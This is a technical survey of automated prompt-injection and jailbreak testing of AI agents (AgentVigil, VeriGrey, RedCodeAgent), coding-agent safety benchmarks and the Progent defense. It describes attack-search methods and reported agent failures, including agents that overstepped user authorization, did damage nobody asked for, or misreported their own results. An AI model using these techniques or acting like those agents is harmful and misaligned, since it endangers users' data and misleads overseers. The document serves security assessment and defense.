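A strong starting corpus of injection templates makes some early successes likely. Wang and colleagues collected their templates from earlier research, online sources and people's rules of thumb. Each template has blanks for details such as the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal. Some use role-play, some imitate the markers that separate parts of the model's input, and some use disguised wording.

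A small helper model, GPT-4o-mini in the experiments, then writes new versions. It uses one of five mutations, which the program picks at random:

- **Shorten** condenses the prompt.
- **Expand** adds context.
- **Rephrase** changes the wording and keeps the meaning.
- **Crossover** combines parts of two prompts.
- **Generate similar** writes a prompt in the same style with different content.

The program tries each new prompt on many tasks, which turns a series of yes-or-no results into a success rate. It adds a bonus for tasks that no earlier prompt in the run had broken:

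score = successes / tasks tried + *b* × newly broken tasks / tasks tried

Here *b* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose one prompt succeeds on 8 of 20 tasks, all of which earlier prompts had already broken, and another succeeds on 6, including 4 new ones. With *b* = 1, the first scores 0.40 and the second scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The bonus keeps the search from refining one trick that only works on the same easy tasks.

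The scores on AgentDojo are noisy, though, because the program tried each new prompt on a random quarter of the tasks to save money. If a quarter is about 35 pairs of a user task and an injection task, a prompt with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 33% to 67%.

### Choosing which prompt to mutate next

If the fuzzer always mutated the prompt with the best score, it might miss a prompt with more potential that has had few tries. Gamblers choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts face the same problem. UCB1, a standard method for solving it, gives each option a bonus that shrinks as that option gets more tries.

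AgentVigil arranges its prompts in a tree, with each new prompt below the one or two it came from. Whenever it tests a new prompt, it adds one visit to every ancestor. It then ranks the seeds by

priority = score + *c* × √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + *ε*))

where *n* is the seed's number of visits, *N* is the total for all seeds, and *c* sets how strongly the search favors less-tried seeds. The small number *ε* prevents division by zero.

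The table works through one selection with invented counts, *c* = 0.5, and *ε* small enough to ignore. The total number of visits is 20.

| Seed | Score | Visits | Exploration bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.45 | 3 | 0.50 | **0.95** |
| C | 0.20 | 5 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

Seed B's priority is 0.45 + 0.5 × √(ln 21 / 3) = 0.95. The fuzzer mutates B even though A has the better score, because B has had only three visits. If it then tests three variants of B, B's visits rise to six and its priority falls to 0.81, below A's 0.86.

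With *c* = 0.1, the fuzzer would have chosen A from the start. Wang and colleagues don't report the values of *c* or *ε*, so it is hard to tell how much the search explored. If new prompts start with zero visits and *ε* is tiny, any prompt the fuzzer has not yet mutated outranks every prompt it has mutated, whatever their scores. The fuzzer could then use much of a short run to try each prompt once.

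### How much the search added

Wang and colleagues ran AgentVigil on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini and on VWA-adv with GPT-4o. VWA-adv tests web agents that work from both text and images. Each task combines an ordinary web task with a malicious text or image, but the researchers used only the text version. Some of the attacks are meant to deceive the agent about an object's properties, such as its color, and others are meant to make it do something the user didn't ask for, such as adding an item to the cart. In both suites, an attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's goal.

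| | AgentDojo, o3-mini | VWA-adv, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Suite's handwritten attacks | 38% | 36% |
| AgentVigil's starting corpus | 63% | 54% |
| After the search | 71% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, 25 of the 33 points gained over the handwritten attacks came from the starting corpus, before any searching. On VWA-adv, the search contributed about half the gain, possibly because it tried 100 variants there, compared with 30 on AgentDojo. The 70% appears to include every prompt from the run, since the five best prompts reached only 60% on the same tasks.

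An ablation on AgentDojo, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, also suggests that the corpus matters. When they replaced the corpus with AgentDojo's handwritten prompts, progress stopped after about four of the ten rounds. When they chose seeds at random instead of using the scores and UCB1, progress was markedly slower. They removed scoring and selection together, so the test does not show whether UCB1 is better than a simpler rule, such as always choosing the highest-scoring seed.

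The prompts also worked on tasks that the search had not used. With o3-mini, the five best succeeded on 65% of AgentDojo's test pairs, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks. In Workspace, the environment closest to the email assistant, the rates were 60% and 22%. The search used 142 pairs and the test used 173, exactly the numbers produced by halving both the user tasks and the attacker's goals in each environment. If Wang and colleagues split them this way, the test shared no requests or goals with the search, which makes it a fairly demanding check.

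### Weaker results on other models and against defenses

The prompts were much less reliable when the researchers reused them on other models. The table gives results on the test tasks, with the handwritten attacks first and AgentVigil's five best prompts second.

| Model | AgentDojo | VWA-adv |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% / 65% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 25% / 19% | 44% / 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% / 43% | 29% / 54% |
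| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% / 4% | 51% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | not tested | 50% / 67% |

The AgentDojo prompts did slightly worse than handwritten ones on GPT-4o, though the two tied at 22% on the pairs used for the search. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AgentVigil's prompts did worse in both suites. After reading some of the attempts, Wang and colleagues suspected that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler prompts. The abstract's claim of strong transfer is therefore true of only some models, so an assessor should run the search against the model the agent uses.

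Claude's results also show that a model's robustness can depend on the test suite. The handwritten attacks worked 8% of the time in one suite and 51% in the other.

Simple defenses often removed AgentVigil's advantage. The researchers tested six of them against prompts AgentVigil had found when the agent had no defenses, using the same tasks.

| Suite and defense | Handwritten | AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|
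| AgentDojo, no defense | 38% | 71% |
| Detector for injected text | 13% | 25% |
| Markers around tool results | 36% | 49% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 21% | 12% |
| VWA-adv, no defense | 36% | 60% |
| Markers and an instruction to put the user first | 34% | 29% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 27% | 33% |
| Markers, instruction and paraphrasing | 30% | 27% |

AgentVigil did worse than the handwritten attacks in three of the six cases, but the final version of the paper describes its success rates under defenses as consistently higher. That version also reports a new search run directly against the repetition defense, and this search reached a 74% success rate. The 12% in the table is therefore mostly due to the earlier prompts not being adapted to this defense.

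### Counting several prompts as one attack

For its selected prompts, AgentVigil counts a task as broken if any of the five works on it. Wang and colleagues don't say how many handwritten prompts they counted in the same way, and the number could make a big difference to the success rate. If one prompt works 38% of the time, five equally good prompts would together break 91% of tasks if their successes were independent. The true figure would be lower, because some tasks are easier than others and the prompts' successes would overlap.

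If five independent prompts each work only 22% of the time, at least one of them will work 71% of the time. The comparison of 71% with 38% therefore doesn't show on its own that AgentVigil found a better prompt, because it may have found a more varied set. Giving both methods the same number of tries would settle the question.

Which count is right also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Someone who can send five emails can try all five prompts, but someone who can leave only one review has to pick a prompt in advance.

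In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report that their search had an average success rate of about 5% against GPT-5 on AgentDojo, and a rate of 30% when any of four attempts could count. Four attempts at 5% each could reach at most 20%, so the two figures must also differ in some other way. They also found that attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

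### A malicious review on a shopping site

For a more realistic case, Wang and colleagues ran a copy of an online shop on their own computers, using open-source software that real shops also run. A user asks a web agent to find a phone screen protector and list the reviewers who mention good fingerprint resistance. The agent needs more than ten steps to search for the product, open its page and read the reviews.

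The attacker posted a review from an ordinary customer account, using a prompt from the VWA-adv search. When the agent read the review, it went to a web address the attacker had chosen. The researchers repeated this with addresses that imitated phishing sites, started malware downloads or carried private data out in the address itself.

The attacker needed only the access any customer has. However, the paper gives no success rate for this case, and the agent was a research tool without a commercial product's safeguards.

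### Watching the agent's tool calls

VeriGrey, which Zhang and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and a Max Planck institute released in March 2026, gives the search more feedback by recording the sequence of tools the agent calls. Ordinary grey-box fuzzers look for new branches in the code, but an agent runs nearly the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites one. If a failed injection makes the agent call tools in a new order, VeriGrey keeps it and tries variations of it.

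VeriGrey also changes how the helper model rewrites prompts. It has the model write a story in which the attacker's goal appears to be a necessary step in the user's task. For example, the story might claim that fixing a bug requires reading a secret file. Zhang and colleagues call this context bridging.

They ran a separate search for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with up to 100 runs of the agent. The table shows the average share of the attacker's goals that each method achieved at least once.

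| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% |

This is not a direct comparison with AgentVigil, whose code was not public at the time. Zhang and colleagues built their own black-box tool. It started from one standard template and mutated each seed only once, so it seems to have lacked AgentVigil's varied corpus and its method of choosing seeds, the parts that mattered in AgentVigil's ablation.

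Most of VeriGrey's gain came from context bridging. Removing it lowered the success rate with GPT-4.1 from 70.7% to 44.0%, while removing the tool-call feedback lowered it to 59.6%. The feedback mattered more for the hardest goals, where removing it cut success from 43.3% to 21.6%. These goals usually take several steps, so the search can build on partial successes.

Context bridging requires a good guess at what the user will ask. A developer testing their own agent knows the user's request and can record the agent's tool calls. An outside attacker sending an email usually knows neither the request nor the tool calls, so VeriGrey's success rates are a better guide to the agent's weaknesses than to how often such an attacker would succeed.

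In Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attack goals, compared with six for the black-box tool. The attacker controlled an outside security scanner that the agent used, and the researchers let the agent act without asking for approval. They also took ten malicious skills (add-on instructions and scripts) from the public marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw. Only one of the ten worked in its original form, so testing the original skills alone would have made the assistant look quite safe. After VeriGrey rewrote them, with at most 20 runs each, all ten worked with Kimi-K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

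### Newer search tools

In May 2026, a group including Song, Guo, Li and Zhaorun Chen, who all worked on Berkeley's earlier agent attacks, released DTap-Red, an automated tool for finding prompt injections. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as part of a set of more than 50 simulated services. DTap-Red can place attack text in user prompts, tool descriptions, skills or outside content, or in a combination of these. It chooses from more than 200 attack strategies and keeps a record of what worked on similar goals.

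When an attack fails, a language model reads the record of the agent's run and reports whether the agent never saw the injection or saw it and refused. These two failures require different changes, but AgentVigil's attacker could not distinguish between them.

The researchers built a fixed test set with DTap-Red, which had up to ten rounds to find an attack that worked on an agent running GPT-5.1. People then selected good examples. When replayed on other agents, the indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time on Google's agent framework with Gemini 3 Pro, 25.2% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 17.7% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.2, they succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's agent framework but 35.6% in OpenClaw, so the program around the model matters too. These rates don't measure how often a new search against each agent would succeed, because the set contains only attacks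 that had already worked on GPT-5.1.

Other groups have built search tools that learn from experience. PIMiner, described in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), records successful strategies and reuses them on new models. With about ten tries per case on AgentDojo, it succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test had only 30 cases, so each rate is rough. But all three are far above the 0 to 2.2% that Gong and colleagues measured on newer models with a single plain instruction, and some of that gap must come from the search.

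OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against defending models that were learning at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the model found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. GPT-Red sometimes gets the target's whole run, often with the probabilities of its words, while AgentVigil gets only a yes or no. In a related test with an untrained attacker, refining one attack over several tries worked better than making the same number of independent tries.

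### When a search finds nothing

A successful injection proves that the agent can fail, although an assessor should rerun it because agents do not always behave the same way. A search that finds no successful injection is much harder to interpret. If *n* independent tries all fail, the chance of success per try is probably below about 3/*n*. VeriGrey used 100 runs per user task, or roughly 11 per goal, and 11 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%. After 100 failures on one goal, the limit is about 3%, but an attacker who could send 100 emails, each with a 3% chance of success, would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

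Even this limit covers only the kinds of prompt that the search generates, and a person or a different tool might try something else. A hundred failed attacks are weaker evidence of safety if they are all variants of one trick than if they are a broad mixture. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that automated testing should aim for attacks that differ substantially from one another, and notes that many developers judge variety by eye or use unpublished lists of strategies.

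An attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's resistance. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that when a stored attack stops working, the weakness may be gone or the attack may fit badly. The one goal VeriGrey missed in Gemini CLI was to schedule a regular download, but the scheduling program was not installed. In one run the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's file anyway, and the test recorded a failure because nothing had been scheduled.

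If a search finds no working injection, an assessor can make that result more informative by running the same search, with the same budget, on an agent with a known weakness. If the search fails there too, it was probably too weak to find anything. The assessor should also report the number of tries per goal, what information was available to the search, and which model it was run against.

AgentVigil and VeriGrey both evaluate an attack within a single session, so a search against the email assistant would have to cover later sessions too in order to test the assistant's memory.

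## Testing whether a coding agent runs or writes harmful code

A coding agent can write and run new programs, while an email assistant can misuse only the tools its developer gave it. A single bad decision by a coding agent may therefore delete a database or send passwords to a stranger. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with a fixed set of dangerous requests. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a later tool that rewrites such requests until the agent complies. Song is a co-author of both papers.

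### Misuse, error and hijacking

The same dangerous command can reach a coding agent in three ways:

- In misuse, the user wants the harm, for example by asking for ransomware.
- In an error, nobody wants it. The user may paste in a script without understanding it, or the agent may delete more than the user meant.
- In a hijacking, an outsider gets the agent to do something its user never asked for, perhaps through a poisoned memory or a file in the project.

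An agent should refuse to write ransomware, but a user about to wipe the wrong folder mainly needs a warning. If an outsider has planted an instruction, the agent should ignore it and finish the user's task. A refusal rate alone can't show whether an agent responds correctly in all three cases.

Every request in RedCode comes from the user, so the benchmark does not measure hijacking. The malware prompts measure misuse. The execution prompts cover both misuse and user error, because a user who pastes in a destructive script by mistake enters the same prompt as one who does it deliberately.

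### Building the execution tests

Guo and colleagues began with 25 risky scenarios in eight domains, such as file systems, websites and program logic. They took 12 from earlier agent-safety benchmarks and 13 from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. For each scenario they wrote a short Python program that carries out the risky action.

GPT-4 and Mistral Large then produced variants with different names, structures and libraries. The researchers discarded any that were harmless or too long and ran the rest without an agent to confirm that each had its dangerous effect. This left 30 programs per scenario.

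GPT-4 also translated the programs into Bash, the command language of most Linux systems, though five scenarios have no Bash version. It rewrote the programs in plain English in two forms, a summary that resembles a request from someone who doesn't program and a description that lists every step.

| Format | From Python | From Bash |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 600 |
| Short summary | 750 | 600 |
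| Step-by-step description | 750 | 600 |
| Total | 2,250 | 1,800 |

With code, the agent only has to run what it receives. With either kind of English, it has to write the program first.

### Telling success, refusal and failure apart

Each test runs in an isolated, disposable Docker container with the files, websites and running processes that the programs need. When the agent stops, a script written for that scenario checks whether the task was carried out. For example, it checks whether a file the agent was told to delete is still there, or whether the output includes the contents of a file it was told to read.

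The result is a rejection if the agent refused, an attack success if the dangerous effect occurred, and an execution failure otherwise. Checking for the effect is much more reliable than trusting the agent's account. In one published case, the agent reported posting a sensitive file online when the server had returned an error.

However, the published scoring procedure searches for phrases such as "I am sorry" before it checks the effect, so it would count an agent that deletes the file and then apologizes as having refused. In their DTap tests, Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. *RedCodeAgent*'s published procedure for deleted files checks the file first, which is the better order. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) also reports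 that relying on written refusals substantially understates how often agents do something unsafe.

A container is also simpler than a company's real systems. *SABER* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, lists features that Docker containers do not fully reproduce, including cloud permissions, multiple users with different rights, and long-running services. An agent that behaves well in a container could still do damage with a real administrator's credentials.

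### What RedCode found in 2024

Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of model and agent framework. Most of the models are now very old, so the rates are out of date, but the patterns are still useful for designing a test.

OpenCodeInterpreter refused most often of the frameworks, and CodeAct least often. ReAct, which has the model write down its reasoning before each action, was in between, and stronger models such as GPT-4 refused more often when using it. OpenCodeInterpreter's higher refusal rate came largely from restrictions in its own code that block certain commands, so the rate is weak evidence of the models' judgment.

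Agents were most cautious about the operating system and file system. They refused most often when asked to change a startup file so that a common command would destroy data, but attempts to copy sensitive files usually succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The agents were least cautious about buggy code, such as a program that generates an encryption key from a predictable number. Guo and colleagues treat this as a serious risk, but the nine scenarios of this kind, out of 25, deserve a separate score. Running a weak encryption program in a container harms nobody unless someone later relies on it. A sensible agent might run the program and point out the flaw, and RedCode would score that as a successful attack.

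The agents' caution was also partly a reaction to terms such as "malicious" in the test websites' addresses, which a real attacker would be unlikely to use. When the researchers replaced these terms with random characters for one OpenCodeInterpreter agent, its refusal rate fell from 23% to 0.8%.

The effect of the input format is clearest in the results for GPT-3.5 with ReAct on the Python scenarios. The failure column is what remains after refusals and successes.

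| Request | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.1% | 1.6% | 79.3% |
| Code with a persuasive introduction | 33.6% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Short summary | 10.0% | 20.9% | 69.1% |
| Step-by-step description | 5.3% | 6.3% | 88.4% |

Agents refused plain-language requests less often than code, but those requests did not always lead to more harm. With a model weaker than GPT-4, short summaries succeeded less often than code because the agent had to write the program itself and got it wrong about a fifth of the time. Guo and colleagues report that with GPT-4, plain language generally led to fewer refusals and more successes. The weaker model's errors therefore prevented some harm, but better coding skill would remove that protection.

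The persuasive introduction backfired, perhaps because it looked like an attempt to get around the rules. Agents refused Bash less often than Python. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt helped somewhat with code. The strongest version cut GPT-3.5's success rate from 79% to 62% for code, but only from 88% to 83% for step-by-step descriptions.

### Requests for malware

The other part of RedCode has 160 prompts, 20 in each of eight categories such as ransomware and spyware. Each prompt gives the model the name and documentation of a Python function to complete. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting code contained everything the documentation described.

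Guo and colleagues tested nine models both on their own and as agents that could revise their code up to five times. The table shows four of the models, with the result for the model on its own first.

| Model | Refused | Accuracy of the malware |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4% / 18.1% | 69.4% / 72.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% / 30.6% | 0% / 32.5% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 11.3% / 1.3% | 49.4% / 79.4% |
| Claude Opus | 98.9% / 96.9% | 1.3% / 3.1% |

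The agents did better at writing malware, but they could see the judge's score and comments while revising, so some of the gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. The paper also reports that models that code better write better malware, with a correlation of 0.448. This is weak evidence from nine models, and Claude Opus is a clear exception because it could code well but refused almost everything.

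Antivirus programs flagged at most 5.6% of any model's output. This is weak evidence either way, since such programs are best at detecting known malware.

### RedCodeAgent

A fixed set of test prompts becomes less useful as developers train models to refuse them. RedCodeAgent instead keeps changing a request until the target agent carries it out, much as a fuzzer varies a program's inputs to find bugs. Guo, Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker can instruct the coding agent directly and that the agent acts without a person's approval.

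The tool consists of a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the main tests) with a memory of past successes, a set of rewriting tools and an evaluator. It works in a loop:

1. It retrieves the three most useful past successes from its memory.
2. It sends the request to the target, either as it stands or after a rewriting tool has changed it.
3. The evaluator reports whether the attack worked and why, for example that the file still exists.
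4. After a failure, the tool tries another rewrite or a combination of several, within a limit of 35 iterations. After a success, it saves a record for later cases.

Its memory uses the same kind of embedding search as the agents described earlier, with a penalty for long attacks:

score = similarity of scenarios + similarity of descriptions − 0.02 × length of the attack

Four of the five rewriting tools are general jailbreak methods, which use gradients, models trained to write prompts, or an evolutionary search. The fifth, code substitution, finds another way to program the same action. This works against agents that block particular commands, because another library often has an equivalent.

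The table compares the unmodified requests with RedCodeAgent's. The execution tests used 810 plain-language requests from a slightly enlarged version of RedCode.

| Target | Test | Unmodified | RedCodeAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | Execution | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| ReAct | Execution | 56.7% | 75.9% |
| MetaGPT | Execution | 25.0% | 45.6% |
| Cursor | Execution | 62.6% | 72.7% |
| Codeium | Execution | 61.0% | 69.9% |
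| OpenCodeInterpreter | Malware | 9.4% | 59.1% |
| ReAct | Malware | 65.6% | 81.5% |

To test the commercial assistants Cursor and Codeium, the researchers reused rewritten requests from the earlier tests and chose each product's basic model. A new search might have found more effective rewrites, but a stronger model might have refused more of the requests.

In most of the execution tests, more than half the requests worked without rewriting. General jailbreak methods often lowered the success rate. One cut it to 29.3% on OpenCodeInterpreter, because a request can avoid a refusal and still produce a program that doesn't do what the attacker wanted.

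RedCodeAgent's advantage also shrinks when the alternatives get more attempts. Trying the unmodified request and each of the four general jailbreak methods in turn would have succeeded on 68.6% of the OpenCodeInterpreter cases, four points less than RedCodeAgent. Guo and colleagues count 82 cases that only RedCodeAgent solved, which implies that the other methods together solved about 50 that it missed. An assessor who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible should probably use RedCodeAgent and the other methods. RedCodeAgent's memory seems to help, since removing it lowered the success rate from 70.3% to 61.2% in a test with the cases in random order.

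### How far to trust the automated judge

Scripts score the execution tests, but a language model judges the malware. Guo and colleagues had people review the cases the model had judged successful, and the reviewers agreed 90.5% of the time. When the model was wrong, it had usually counted incomplete code or an outline with no real implementation as a success.

This check left out the cases that the judge had called failures, so there is no estimate of how many successes the judge missed. If the 90.5% applied equally to both targets, the malware rates would fall from 59% and 82% to about 53% and 74%.

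Even these figures are inflated, because the scoring counts incomplete malicious code as a success. *RedCodeAgent* also reports results on a third benchmark, RMCbench, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Those results show how often the agent refused but very little about whether its code would work.

### Current coding agents

Newer benchmarks test agents in current use and separate the three situations better. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 models with five harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run its actions. Its 212 dangerous tasks include harmful requests from the user and attacks hidden in files, search results or command output. Scripts again check for real effects.

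Each dangerous task has a harmless version. A dangerous task counts only if the agent completes the harmless version in all four runs, so that an agent doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent. The table shows the share of counted tasks on which the agent caused harm in at least one of four runs.

| Model | Lowest to highest, by harness |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7–33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9–28.7% |
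| GLM-5.3 | 28.4–77.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5–43.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.8–65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.5–63.6% |

Since one harmful run in four is enough to count, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 20.9% means that between about 5% and 21% of its individual runs caused harm. Feng and colleagues turned off the permission checks in Claude Code and Codex, so users who leave them on should be safer. With those limits, the table shows that newer models can be much safer than their predecessors, as with Claude, and that the harness can matter as much as the model, as with GLM.

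Some agents went ahead even after recognizing the danger. Kimi K3 noted that a change would expose customers' data to anyone with a link. It then made the change, reasoning that Codex's instructions to work autonomously did not allow it to stop and ask. Another agent tried out a suspicious program on copied files in a folder it called a sandbox. The folder did not restrict the program, which wrote ten junk files into the real workspace.

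The results are worse for harm that agents cause by mistake. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four recent agents 150 ordinary-looking tasks. The agents completed 95% of the tasks, but in 58% of all tasks they completed the work and also did damage nobody had asked for. Asked to merge two files with a script that could safely run twice, one agent made the script safe to rerun by emptying the second file. Claude Opus 4.8, which did comparatively well in *V³AST-Bench*, caused such damage in 72% of the tasks, so resistance to attacks is a poor guide to carefulness. The researchers kept only tasks on which weaker agents had already done harm, so these rates don't apply to everyday work.

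*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates across 500 harmless requests containing traps, such as a cleanup job in a folder that also holds the only copy of some credentials. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI went beyond what the user had authorized in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, exceeded its authorization in 0.2 to 4.5%. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, found an overall rate of about one task in five.

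In one set of paired tests, Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated exactly what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped 17.1% of the time when the request left that out. Users can therefore protect themselves to some extent by stating the limits, and a benchmark that always states them will make agents look safer than they are.

### When the agent's memory or tools are compromised

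DTap tested both misuse and hijacking, and the coding results suggest that an agent's record on misuse doesn't predict how it responds to hijacking. The table gives attack success rates.

| Agent | User asks for harm | Outsider hijacks the agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.9% | 9.5% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 | 32.9% | 65.3% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | 28.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 56.0% |
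| Google's framework with Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 77.9% |

The two columns use different tasks, so the gap within a row could reflect how hard the tasks are. But a difference in difficulty can't explain why DeepSeek is far worse than GPT-5.2 in one column and far better in the other. An assessor with only the misuse scores would choose the wrong model for an agent that reads untrusted files.

An attack's success also depends on where the attacker's text arrives. Chen and colleagues found that attacks through tools and skills generally succeeded more often than attacks through outside content such as email. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports a similar difference for Codex with GPT-5.4. Ordinary indirect injections succeeded in 23.3% of cases, while attacks through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent reads, led to the attacker's action in 63.3%. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5,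 the figures were 16.7% and 13.3%, so not every agent has this weakness. Each figure is based on only 30 cases, so the difference for Claude is a single case.

RedCode is still relevant to compromised agents, but in a narrower way. If an agent mistakes a planted instruction for its user's wishes, the only protection left inside the model is that it may refuse the action itself. RedCode's results suggest that this protection works best against commands well known to be dangerous and poorly against less obviously harmful ones. An attacker can choose one of the latter, such as a command to install a flawed software package, which most of the coding agents in Gadgil and colleagues' memory tests did.

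*RedCodeAgent* includes a small injection test in which the researchers put the attack in the user's own message, after an ordinary programming question. The attack succeeded about as often with the question (53.3%) as without it (54.4%). The test does not cover text that arrives through memory or a tool.

An assessor could reuse RedCode's containers and scripts for a proper hijacking test. The assessor would put an instruction to take a dangerous action in a memory file or a tool description, have the user ask for something harmless, and run the script to check whether the action had its effect in the container. Having the user request the same action directly would show whether the agent is more or less likely to carry it out when the instruction comes from its memory.

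## Limiting which tool calls an agent may make

Because a hijacked model may not refuse a dangerous action, a separate program can check each tool call before it runs and block any that the task doesn't need. This applies least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task requires.

Progent is Berkeley's best-developed system for limiting an agent's tool calls. Shi and colleagues in Song's group first posted it in April 2025, and a revised version from May 2026 adds a formal check on changes to an agent's permissions.

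A cruder approach is to remove the tools a task doesn't need, but an assistant that has to send one message still needs a tool that can send anything to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things a developer can limit: the tools the agent sees, whether the current step may use them, the arguments it gives them, the data they return, and the authority the agent passes to other agents. Progent's rules cover tools and their arguments. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they limit which tools an agent can use but by default do not check whether each call is authorized.

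### The policy language

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one named tool, under conditions on the arguments. In simplified notation, a rule might read:

allow send_email when recipient = Maria

Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern, and a rule can combine several of them. When the agent requests a tool call, Progent does the following:

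1. It finds the rules for that tool.
2. It sorts them by priority, putting "forbid" before "allow" when two rules have the same priority.
3. It obeys the first rule whose conditions the call meets.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

Progent checks tool calls with ordinary code, not a language model, so injected text cannot override its decision. When Progent blocks a call, it normally sends the agent a fallback message that gives the reason and suggests trying another tool or other arguments. A developer can instead set Progent to end the run or ask the user.

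Progent blocks tool calls by default, so the developer doesn't have to predict every attack. But any legitimate call the rules leave out will fail.

Developers and users can also write generic rules, which apply to every task. When a generic rule conflicts with a rule for the current task, their priorities decide which one applies. For example, if a generic rule forbids email to anyone outside the company and a task rule allows email to a supplier, Progent blocks the message unless the task rule has the higher priority. A ban that should always hold therefore needs a high priority. A generic "allow" rule with a high priority is riskier, because it allows a tool in every task, even when the task's own rules would forbid it.

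### An emailed to-do list

Progent has a language model write new rules for each request, because writing them by hand would be impractical. The model writes the first policy from only the tool descriptions and the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content, so a hostile email cannot influence this policy.

But the request does not always contain enough information. In Progent's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that someone has emailed. The steps below apply that example to the email assistant, with invented names and rules.

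1. The user types, "Do the tasks on the list David sent me." From this, the policy model writes one rule, which allows inbox searches when the sender is David. It does not allow any sending, because the request doesn't say what is on the list.
2. The assistant finds David's email, which asks the user to send Maria the latest budget figures.
3. The policy model proposes two more rules. One allows inbox searches for the word "budget", and the other allows sending email when the recipient is Maria. Both would permit new calls, so Progent asks the user, who approves them.
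4. The budget search returns the figures, along with a stranger's email that contains an injection. The assistant falls for it and tries to forward the inbox to the stranger.
5. No rule allows the forwarding tool, so Progent blocks the call and tells the assistant why. The assistant returns to the task and sends Maria the figures.

The injection fooled the model but had no effect outside it. A more careful attacker would also include text meant to get the policy model to propose a rule that allows forwarding.

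Progent makes this harder by splitting each policy update into two stages. A model first decides whether the latest tool call might warrant an update, without seeing the call's result. A model reads the result and writes a new policy only if the answer is yes. But a search for the budget figures could justify an update, so in step 4 the policy model may well read the stranger's email.

In the 2025 version of Progent, policy updates took effect immediately, and the only protection was the policy model's judgment. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) warned that these updates could make a policy too permissive and suggested having a separate model evaluate each update. The May 2026 version of Progent uses a solver for this instead.

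### Checking whether an update adds permissions

An SMT solver is a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The 2025 version of Progent used one to warn people about overlapping rules. The new version uses it to compare each proposed policy with the current one.

Let *C*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* permits, after taking account of priorities and blocking by default. An update from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

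*C*(*P*′) ⊆ *C*(*P*)

which means that the old policy already permitted everything the new one permits. Otherwise, the update is an expansion. There are far too many possible calls to check one by one, so the solver looks for a single counterexample, a call that *P*′ permits and *P* does not.

Suppose the current policy allows email to Maria or David, and the model proposes allowing email only to Maria. The solver needs a recipient *r* such that

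*r* = Maria, and not (*r* = Maria or *r* = David)

Only Maria meets the first condition, and the second rules her out, so there is no counterexample. The update therefore narrows the set of allowed tool calls, and Progent applies it automatically.

Now suppose the model proposes replacing David with Eve. The conditions become

(*r* = Maria or *r* = Eve), and not (*r* = Maria or *r* = David)

Eve satisfies both. The update is therefore an expansion, even though the list still has two names, and Progent needs approval before applying it.

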